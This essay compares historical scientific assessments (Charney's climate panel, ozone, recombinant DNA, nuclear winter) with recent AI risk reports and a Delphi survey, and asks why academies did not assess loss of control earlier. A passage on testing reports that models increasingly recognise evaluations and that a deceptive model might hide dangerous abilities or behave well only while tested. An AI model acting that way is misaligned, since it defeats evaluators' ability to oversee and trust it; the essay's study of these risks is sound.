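The National Academies' list has more than thirty entries from March 2022 to mid-2026, on subjects including cancer care, electricity, education and weather forecasting. No title mentions loss of control. The closest are a 2022 opinion piece about ensuring human control over systems that contain AI and a 2025 feature on making machine learning safer where mistakes have serious consequences.

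| | Charney report, 1979 | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 | Academy on cybersecurity, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | White House science office | Leaders at the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly | No government requester named |
| Question | How much would doubled carbon dioxide warm the surface? | What can general-purpose AI do, what are its emerging risks, and how can people manage them? | What are the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI? | How will AI change cyberattack and defence? |
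| Independence of the evidence | Five runs from two separate modelling groups | Many studies, but companies control much of the data | Many studies, with heavy use of Bengio's report | A few experts' reading of existing work |
| Central estimate | Near 3°C | None for loss of control | None for loss of control | None |
| How disagreement appears | As a range, ±1.5°C | In words; nobody has to agree with every finding | "Broad consensus"; nobody has to endorse every point | One joint text |
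| Reviewers | A group other than the authors | Specialists, government nominees, companies and civil society | None described | None named in the announcement |
| What followed | The White House and Congress asked for further studies | Presentation at India's AI summit in February 2026 | Discussion in Geneva; another report due for a meeting in May 2027 | Nobody had undertaken to respond |

The requests behind the two international reports are at least as formal as the one Frank Press sent in 1979, and many more people worked on the answers. The biggest difference is that neither group, unlike Charney's, had a question that a single figure could answer, and asking forty people instead of nine would not have changed that.

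### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did ask for figures. They used a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey had 272 participants from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

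The survey divided the dangers of AI into 24 risks, and people rated only those they felt qualified to judge. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. They did this once assuming "business as usual", in which companies and governments take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that companies and governments take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures.

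The participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual. With pragmatic measures, they still put five above 10% and all 24 at 5% or more.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
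| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

"Catastrophic" here covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible, such as democracy or privacy. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, which makes a million deaths equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion in damage. Someone who gave a risk a 20% chance of catastrophe may have been thinking of an expensive series of cyberattacks rather than mass death, and the published percentage does not distinguish between the two.

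*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns in a footnote against adding the risks together, because the researchers never asked how likely at least one catastrophe was. Suppose each of the 18 risks has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If a single event would count as a catastrophe under all 18 headings, the chance is 10%. The true figure is probably well below 85%, because the categories overlap. Competition between developers, for example, is dangerous mostly because it makes the other risks worse.

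The sample probably leans towards concern. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people through their own database and referrals, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other participants came through professional networks or nominated themselves. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. They add that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

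Other surveys have produced very different numbers. Saeri and colleagues cite a tournament in which forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. They also cite tournament estimates of 0.01 to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, defined as some 800 million deaths. These figures don't contradict the 21.5%, because they are estimates of different things. But an official who hears all three could easily conclude that experts know nothing, or choose the figure that best suits existing policy.

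### Why a polled probability differs from climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is a property of the planet and does not depend on what people decide to do, whereas the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 depends partly on decisions that officials make after reading the estimate. Charney's panel kept such decisions out of its question by taking the doubling of carbon dioxide as given. Saeri and colleagues tried something similar with their two scenarios, but they described the pragmatic measures in a single sentence and concede that participants may have imagined different policies.

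Charney's panel also built its first estimate from parts, so anyone could check the forcing and the feedbacks separately. The panel found that JASON's forcing was too large by checking it this way. Participants in the Delphi study gave reasons for their answers, but no calculation leads from those reasons to 21.5%, so a critic who believes the right figure is 2% cannot identify a mistaken step.

Additional participants contribute less independent evidence when their errors are correlated. The formula for correlated estimates, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), applies to people as well as to climate models. In the Delphi study, between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. If the correlation between their errors was 0.3, 163 people were equivalent to 3.3 independent estimates and 34 people to 3.1. Nobody knows the real correlation, but a Delphi study probably raises it, because participants see one another's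 answers before revising their own. The study is also not a fully separate check on the International AI Safety Report, because at least six of that report's writers are among the study's named authors, most of whom were participants.

Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, calculated by repeatedly resampling the experts' answers. The interval therefore measures how much the average might have changed with other experts of the same kind, but not any error that all such experts might share.

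Waiting until 2030 will not test the estimate very well. Someone might think the true chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by then is equally likely to be 21.5% or 1%. If no catastrophe happens, the probability that the higher figure was right falls only from 50% to 44%. Scoring all 24 estimates together would be more informative, though the overlap between the risks limits how much anyone could learn.

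Charney's panel also relied on judgement to choose its margins, but it was adjusting results from physical models. The Delphi study had no comparable results to adjust.

### One figure or a spread of views

An average can conceal what experts think, which is one reason to report the spread of their views without a single figure. An average of 21.5% could mean that every expert answered close to that, or that half said 2% and half said 41%. Officials have a shared estimate in the first case, but in the second they ought to find out what the two camps disagree about. The Delphi results seem closer to the second case. Saeri and colleagues report that participants disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment.

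A published figure can also outlast the evidence for it. Charney's range stayed in use for four decades and did little harm because it was about right. Nobody can be as confident that a first estimate of machine intelligence risk would be about right, and a committee might find a poor estimate just as awkward to withdraw as a good one.

On the other hand, officials have to decide how much to spend on safeguards, and that depends on the size of the risk. If there is a 20% chance of $100 billion in damage, the expected loss is $20 billion. If the chance is 0.1%, it is $100 million. If a panel writes only that experts disagree, each official has to guess which experts are right. The panel also makes its own errors hard to find, as the panels of 2016 and 2017 did with their vague wording. If the panel gives no figure, officials will take one from somewhere else, quite possibly from a survey like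 this one.

The case for numbers seems stronger, provided that a panel publishes more than an average. It could define one event precisely, ask each member for a probability, and print all the answers without names, along with the reasons for the highest and lowest. Readers could then calculate a median and see how closely the members agreed. This would sacrifice some of the authority that Hilgartner attributes to a committee that speaks with one voice. But the UN panel and Bengio's team have already given up most of that authority by telling readers that nobody has to agree with everything in their reports.

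### Whether testing can replace a panel's judgement

Some governments now test AI systems directly, so they no longer have to rely only on what experts believe about them. Britain set up the first government institute for this in 2023. Now called the AI Security Institute, it also provides part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. Researchers at such institutes can give a model a task, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and record whether it succeeds. Other researchers with access to the same model can repeat the test.

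One measurement of AI comes fairly close to what Keeling did for carbon dioxide, because it shows a clear trend that sceptics and worriers can both accept. METR, a non-profit research group, estimates the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete, judged by how long they take a human expert. In the data that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reproduces, this length was doubling every 6.6 months and more recently every 4.6 months. Over two years, the slower rate would multiply it by about 12 and the faster one by about 37.

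Like Keeling's curve, the trend in task length does not show what will happen as a result. Charney's panel needed the forcing and the feedback parameter to estimate warming from carbon dioxide. Nobody has an equivalent way to estimate the probability of harm from the length of tasks an AI system can complete, and any such estimate would have to account for the safeguards around the system as well as the system itself. Doubling the task length might make an agent far more dangerous in one setting and only more useful in another.

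Tests are also better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out. If a model breaks into a well-defended network during a test, that settles whether it can. But if an agent never violates its safety instructions in 1,000 runs, a standard statistical rule lets researchers be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. With a million uses a day, the agent could still violate its instructions up to about 3,000 times daily.

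Even that calculation assumes that the agent behaves in a test as it does in ordinary use. Both the UN panel and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A model that can also deceive might hide a dangerous ability, or behave well only during the test. Climate scientists never had this problem, because measuring carbon dioxide does not change how it absorbs infrared.

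The testers are also not always as independent as they need to be. According to the UN panel, companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the test data that the companies choose to share. An institute could gain much more authority if it had the right to examine any advanced model, choose its own tests and publish the results without the developer's permission.

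With such access, testers could gather evidence on a question nearly as narrow as Charney's. They might assume a certain level of capability, specify the safeguards, and ask how often an agent would violate its instructions and escape detection. Someone would still have to judge whether the tests resembled real use and which failures they had probably missed. Charney's panel had to make the same kind of judgement about its climate models.

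## Why no academy assessed machine intelligence risk earlier

No known archive records a decision by the Academy not to assess machine intelligence risk, so any account of its reasons is inference. The best evidence comes from how it treated three other dangers that nobody had yet seen cause harm: bacteria carrying foreign genes, the thinning of the ozone layer, and nuclear winter. The Academy reported on all three between 1974 and the end of 1984, in two cases with much weaker evidence than Charney's panel had.

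For most of the time since the 1950s, a panel on machine intelligence would have had very little to examine. Only the lack of an assessment from about 2014 to 2023 needs explaining. The main reason is probably that most prominent AI researchers thought the danger was remote, and officials believed them.

### Seven explanations

| Explanation | What one should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| No official asked | The Academy leaves a danger alone until an official requests a study |
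| Nobody had an agreed quantity or independent models to compare | The Academy takes up only dangers it can estimate |
| Researchers had published too little | Panels follow soon after someone publishes a specific mechanism |
| Leading AI researchers thought the danger remote or misconceived | Panels follow when the people doing the work begin to worry |
| Failed forecasts had discredited the field | Officials stop listening after false alarms |
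| Sponsors wanted capability | Agencies do not pay for studies of harm from a technology they want |
| There was nothing to assess | An honest panel would have come back empty-handed |

These explanations overlap. If researchers think a danger is silly, few will write about it, and officials will hear no reason to ask for an assessment. The three Academy cases are also a limited test, because the Academy acted in all of them. If it acted without an agreed number, a number was not essential, but successes alone cannot show which conditions are enough.

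| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Ozone, 1976 | Nuclear winter, 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the answer | Biologists at a research conference | A federal task force that had tied regulation to it | The Defense Department, after an Academy panel proposed the study |
| Evidence | A new technique, with almost no data on its hazards | A chemical mechanism and several independent calculations, but no measured loss | Early computer models and very rough estimates of smoke |
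| What the panel committed itself to | No estimate, but a pause on two types of experiment | An eventual loss of about 7%, within a range of 2 to 20% | A "clear possibility" of severe effects |

### A warning without an estimate

By 1973 biologists could cut a piece of DNA from one organism and join it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. That summer, scientists at a conference on nucleic acids asked the Academy to consider the hazards. The Academy "bounced the problem right back to the molecular biologists", as Time's *Doomsday* put it. The Academy's president, Philip Handler, turned to Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University who worked on such molecules himself.

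Berg had already given up a plan to put tumour virus genes into bacteria. According to Time, he was shocked to learn that other scientists were requesting plasmids for the same kind of experiment. In April 1974 he gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which quickly agreed to ask for a temporary ban.

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a committee's letter to *Science*, warned that bacteria altered with the new molecules might spread unpredictably. Biologists were copying the molecules in *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. The committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA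 from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself.

The committee gave no probability or range. It wrote that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", because there were few experimental data. It also admitted that the pause might end some worthwhile research. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium. About 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to discuss how to resume the work safely.

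This case shows that two of the explanations do not hold in general. The Academy acted without a request from an official, and it did not need a number. It also acted before there was much literature on the hazards.

But Berg's committee could name the experiments it wanted to stop, precisely enough for any laboratory to know whether it was doing one. In 1974, or in 1994, nobody could have named an AI experiment that brought the danger closer in the same way.

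Berg's committee was also warning against its own members' interests. Its references show that at least four of the eleven signers (Herbert Boyer, Stanley Cohen, Ronald Davis and David Hogness) were already joining DNA from different sources. When people ask to stop their own work, outsiders have good reason to take the worry seriously. The AI researchers who later held their own Asilomar meeting wanted to reassure the public instead. Once the people closest to the work were offering reassurance, an official would have needed unusual confidence to ask the Academy for a second opinion.

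Specifying which experiments to stop is not enough either. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter was about as specific as Berg's request, and many AI researchers signed it, but no major laboratory stopped. It asked competing companies to give up a lead, whereas Berg had asked scientists who mostly knew one another to delay some academic papers.

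### A calculated loss that nobody had measured

Chlorofluorocarbons were the gases in most spray cans and refrigerators. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

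Within months, two federal councils took this up, setting up the Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere in January 1975. Its report, *Fluorocarbons and the Environment* (1975), called the releases a legitimate cause for concern. The Academy was already studying the question, and the task force recommended that agencies begin writing restrictions if the Academy confirmed its assessment. Officials had therefore committed themselves to act on the Academy's answer before they had it, whereas Frank Press's office made no such commitment in 1979.

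The evidence was a calculation of ozone loss that several scientists had made independently, with results that agreed within about a factor of two. Nobody had measured any loss, and nobody was likely to for a long time. The task force thought average ozone would have to fall by 5 to 10%, and stay down for several years, before anyone could confidently blame people rather than natural variation.

The Academy's two groups reported in September 1976, and Physics Today's *Academy delays decision on fluorocarbon regulation* (1976) summarised their findings. If releases continued at the 1973 rate, the ozone layer would eventually lose about 7%, and half of that loss would take roughly 50 years. A simple curve with those two properties is

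loss after t years = 7% × (1 − 2^(−t/50))

The ozone loss starts at about 0.1% a year, the initial rate in Resources' *Aerosol Sprays*. On this curve it reaches 5%, the smallest loss the task force thought detectable, only after about 90 years. Most of the damage would therefore have happened before anyone could measure it, as with the warming that the oceans delay.

The panel traced its range of 2 to 20% to specific gaps in knowledge. Measurements of seven reaction rates contributed a fivefold range, the one-dimensional model of the atmosphere a threefold range, and two other sources a twofold range each. Because independent errors seldom all go in the same direction, the combined range should be smaller than the sixtyfold product of these factors. Taking the square root of the sum of their squared logarithms and converting back gives about ninefold, close to the panel's tenfold range.

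The panel warned that this range left out chemical reactions nobody had yet recognised, a real danger because one had turned up during the study. Including chlorine nitrate, a compound that temporarily ties up chlorine, lowered the predicted loss from about 13% by a factor of about 1.85. Nobody had yet shown that the stratosphere contained any chlorine nitrate.

The Academy called regulation "almost certain to be necessary" but recommended a delay of up to two years to reduce the uncertainties, according to *Fluorocarbons*, Hoffmann and Klauder's environmental impact statement for the Food and Drug Administration. But on 12 October, 29 days after the Academy reported, the head of the agency announced that he would begin phasing out the gases in the products he regulated. He accepted that more research would help, but he saw little benefit in spray cans that were mostly a convenience.

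Another Academy panel soon raised the estimate of eventual ozone loss to 16.5% (Jacobs, 1980, *New assessments of ozone depletion*), while a British government report expressed doubt that such figures meant much. The new figure was more than double the old one but still within the original range, so the range had been useful even though the best estimate had not held up.

Warnings about machine intelligence had no comparable chain of steps that anyone could check. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. His argument was clear, but no laboratory in 1965 could measure how much one generation of machines would improve the next, the quantity that corresponds to a reaction rate in the ozone case. A panel on Good's argument would have had a single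 source of uncertainty and no way to estimate its size, whereas the ozone panel could estimate the size of each of its four sources of uncertainty.

### A "clear possibility" from very uncertain models

The Academy had already studied the worldwide effects of nuclear war, at the request of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Atomic Archive's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War* describes that 1975 study as an inquiry into all possible consequences, including damage to the ozone layer. The study had a formal request, a panel and the Academy's name, but it missed the importance of smoke. Nobody had yet published the idea that burning cities might darken the sky.

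Scientists came to that idea largely by accident. In 1980 some proposed that dust from a meteor had wiped out more than half of all species, which made others wonder about dust from nuclear explosions. Separately, a Swedish journal commissioned Paul Crutzen to write about nuclear war and the ozone layer. He and John Birks extended the work to fires and found that the smoke might matter more than the ozone damage.

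In *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985), Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger told Congress how the Academy became involved. By his account, an Academy panel met in April 1982 to discuss dust, heard about the smoke, and recommended a full investigation, which the Defense Nuclear Agency agreed to sponsor the following year. Frank Press, by then the chairman of the National Research Council, wrote in his foreword only that the department had asked for the study in early 1983. The accounts can both be true, since the Academy could have suggested the study and then received a formal request for it. If so, the lack of an official request is a weak explanation for any gap in the Academy's work, because the Academy can seek one.

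Eighteen people wrote the National Research Council's *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985). They included two retired admirals, but also Birks, Richard Turco and Brian Toon, who had co-written the two papers that raised the alarm. The committee started from the model that Turco and Toon had worked on, so it was much less independent of the evidence than Charney's panel was.

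The committee assumed a war of about 6,500 megatons, roughly half the world's arsenal, and had to estimate how much would burn, how much of that would become smoke, how high the smoke would rise and how soon rain would remove it. Errors in these estimates matter a great deal because the light that gets through falls exponentially as smoke increases. Suppose a layer of smoke that only absorbs light lets 10% of it through. Twice as much smoke would let through 1%, and a tenth as much would let through 79%. A tenfold error could therefore be the difference between a hazy day and near-darkness, and estimates sometimes differed by more than that. Weinberger cited a later study of fires outside cities that found between 30 and almost 300 times less smoke than the original model assumed.

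Some reviewers told the committee that the only valid conclusion was that nobody could yet calculate the effects. The committee disagreed and gave three reasons in its summary, which Knox (1984) circulated to colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in *The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study*. With so much at stake, waiting for a strong scientific case might be unwise. Readers might also mistake a report without conclusions for a refutation. Finally, doing the calculations would show which uncertainties mattered most and deserved research. Knox thought the report could have been better but was relieved that it was as good as it was.

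The committee was right to worry about silence, as ITPro's headline about JASON's 2017 report later showed.

The committee found a "clear possibility" that a nuclear war would severely affect much of the northern temperate zone, unless the effects fell near the mild end of their ranges or the committee had overlooked something. It would not endorse any specific figure. *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (Turco, 1986) reports that Canadian and international assessments reached the same conclusion, though Turco was not a neutral judge.

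The report led to very little change in policy. Weinberger accepted its account of the uncertainties but told Congress that deterrence, arms control and missile defence all remained "fundamentally sound". He argued that the possibility of climatic effects made it more urgent to modernise the arsenal. Research continued, and the Defense Department's spending on it rose from $400,000 in 1983 to a planned $2.5 million in 1986. Attention later faded, but the uncertainty remained, and in 2024 the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* still recommended a sustained research programme to reduce it.

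The nuclear winter study is the best evidence against the view that sponsors' interests explain why no academy assessed AI risk earlier. The Defense Department owned the weapons and meant to keep them, yet it paid for a study of how they might ruin the climate. Its interests may have affected the study's scope, since it asked the committee to leave out the consequences for life on Earth, and they surely affected how Weinberger responded to the findings.

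### Wiener's resignation

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the best-known early critic of intelligent machines. He had left the Academy, but the dates rule out a connection between his departure and his criticism.

Segal (1992), in *Norbert Wiener*, prints part of the resignation letter Wiener sent to the Academy's president, Frank Jewett, on 22 September 1941. Wiener objected to honours, writing that he had always regarded exclusiveness as useful chiefly for "selling unwanted junk to parvenus", and that prizes hurt the losers and often did the winners no good. He also thought the Academy's roles were incompatible. He did not mention machines. He published *Cybernetics*, the book that made him famous outside mathematics, seven years later.

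Jewett urged Wiener to stay and reform the Academy from inside, and apologised for not having found a problem that would show him the value of such a body. The Academy's council accepted the resignation "with regret" in October.

After the war, a scientist at an aircraft company asked Wiener for an account of some of his wartime research. In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener protested at being asked to help with rearmament. This quarrel with the military was separate from his resignation and probably did more to distance him from the agencies that paid for Academy studies, though no document shows that anyone refused to listen to him because of it.

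Wiener still had an audience after he left the Academy. In 1960 he warned in *Science* that a machine might pursue a goal faster than people could intervene, so they should be sure it was the goal they wanted. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a program that learned to play draughts, replied in the same journal that machines have no will of their own and only carry out their programmers' instructions. Even as a non-member, Wiener could have written to the Academy, as the biologists did in 1973, or served on a committee. He died in March 1964, so his departure at most deprived the Academy of an inside advocate during years when computers could do very little.

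### The pioneers who stayed

The Academy elected several founders of AI: Claude Shannon in 1956, Herbert Simon in 1967, Allen Newell in 1972, Marvin Minsky in 1973 and John McCarthy in 1989. Four of the five were already members when Berg's committee wrote its letter, and they could have raised the subject.

Simon, McCarthy and Minsky mostly expected powerful machines without expecting a catastrophe. Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years, in a book mainly about jobs and management. McCarthy argued in the 1990s that designers should not give robots humanlike emotions, which treats the danger as something sensible engineers can avoid. Minsky's view was closest to Wiener's. In a 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names*, he warned that it is risky to give a machine a goal without understanding how it will carry it out, and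 riskier still if the machine can improve itself. This warning appeared in a science fiction book, though, and no record has been found of him or the others asking the Academy for a study.

This is a small group, and a few remarks cannot establish what they thought over forty years. But their optimism makes one version of the expert-opinion explanation less convincing, namely that experts ignored the danger because they thought capable machines were centuries away. Simon thought such machines were close and apparently still saw no great danger in them. In the 2010s, by contrast, many researchers said they were not worried because such machines were too distant to matter.

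The temperament of the Academy's leaders may be another obstacle, since people who favour a moderate tone about risk might well find a warning about runaway machines embarrassing. Henderson (2020), in *Between complacency and panic*, shows that the leaders had long favoured such a tone. Handler published an article with the same title in 1973. In July 1977 Press told President Carter that climate change was a real and urgent threat, and recommended a policy that was "neither complacent nor panicky".

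A taste for moderation affects how a panel words its findings much more than whether it meets. Handler was the president who turned to Berg, and Frank Press signed the foreword to the nuclear winter report. William Press, a physicist who served on the nuclear winter committee and later on the reassuring AI100 panel of 2016, was evidently willing to put his name to a warning of possible catastrophe when he thought the evidence supported it.

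### What changed before governments asked

Whatever had been holding governments back should have changed shortly before the Bletchley summit of November 2023.

A lack of research does not fully explain the delay. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how advanced AI might escape human control. Two years later, researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere set out practical problems for study in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. By 2017 a panel would have had a good deal to review, but governments waited another six years before convening one.

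The field's reputation also recovered too early to explain the delay. Deep learning had had public successes since about 2012, and AlphaGo's victory in 2016 made news around the world. Even before that, failed forecasts had not interrupted funding for long. In 1983, the year the Defense Department asked about nuclear winter, its research agency began a programme that spent roughly a billion dollars on AI and advanced computing over the next decade. Officials who trusted the field enough to fund it on that scale could also have asked what might go wrong.

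Two things did change in the year before the Bletchley summit. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which let ministers see for themselves what the technology could do. Then some of the most respected researchers said publicly that they were worried. Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Later that month, five months before the summit, he, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

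This looks much like 1973, when the people doing the work raised the alarm and an assessment followed within about a year. But ChatGPT is a serious rival explanation. It changed the minds of researchers and officials at about the same time, so nobody can tell from this one episode whether Hinton or ChatGPT alone would have been enough to persuade leaders.

The Defense Department cited the open letter of January 2015 when it asked JASON its one question about safety, years before any chatbot had impressed the public. A public statement by researchers was enough to prompt an official question, though a narrow one. The Department asked no more safety questions after JASON's reassuring reply.

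Other conditions had not changed when governments asked for an assessment in 2023. Nobody yet had an agreed measure of the danger or independent models of it, and governments still wanted capable AI at least as much as before.

The Academy itself still had not assessed loss of control by mid-2026. None of the seven explanations accounts for this well. Leading researchers were worried, the literature was large, and the Academy had shown in 2025 that it would fund an urgent review itself. Its leaders may have thought that Bengio's report and the UN panel already covered the subject, or they may have been waiting for an American official to ask, but these are guesses.

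### How the explanations rank

The strongest explanation is that leading AI researchers dismissed the risk. In 1974 practising scientists prompted an assessment by voicing their concerns publicly, and in 2015 and 2023 worried AI researchers at least got official attention. The panels of 2009, 2016 and 2017 had the opposite effect, since each gave officials a reason not to ask further. The explanation is weakest before about 1990, when even worried researchers would have had little evidence to show a panel.

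For those years, the thin literature is a better explanation, and nuclear winter is the strongest evidence for it. In 1975 the Academy examined nuclear war but overlooked the smoke. Within a year of the first paper on smoke, it had found a sponsor for a new study. A panel reviews what others have found, so it can easily miss a danger nobody has worked on. The absence of an assessment was therefore never good evidence that AI was safe.

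The simplest explanation is that there was nothing to assess, and this was true for longer than people worried about AI may want to accept. A panel in 1985 could have said that loss of control was conceivable, that nobody could estimate it, and that no current experiment was worth stopping, but officials could have done nothing useful with those findings. By about 2016 the explanation is much harder to defend. A panel could then have done what the nuclear winter committee did, and set out the possible mechanism, the largest uncertainties and the research that would reduce them. A resulting programme as small as the Defense Department's first one on nuclear winter would have cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year in 1983 prices.

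No official asked the Academy to assess machine intelligence risk earlier, but that explains little without a reason why nobody asked. Biologists acted without an official request in 1973, and the Academy seems to have prompted its own request in 1982. A request still affects what happens to the findings. The ozone study had quick results largely because a task force had promised to act on it.

Sponsors' interest in capability ranks next as an explanation. It is consistent with the record from 1963 to 2016, when funders mostly asked whether AI worked. But the Defense Department funded the nuclear winter study, which shows that such interests can be overcome, at least when Congress and the public are paying attention. Failed forecasts rank lower. They clearly affected Lighthill in 1972, but there is little sign that they influenced the later panels, which argued from the limits of current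 methods.

The lack of an agreed quantity is the weakest reason why no panel met earlier, since Berg's committee met without one and the nuclear winter committee refused to endorse one. It explains much better why the panels that met in the 2020s produced no estimate comparable to Charney's 3°C.

New documents could change this ranking of explanations. If the Academy's files for 2015 to 2017 contained a proposal for a study of AI risk that failed only because no agency would pay for it, the missing request and the sponsors' interests would become the top two explanations.
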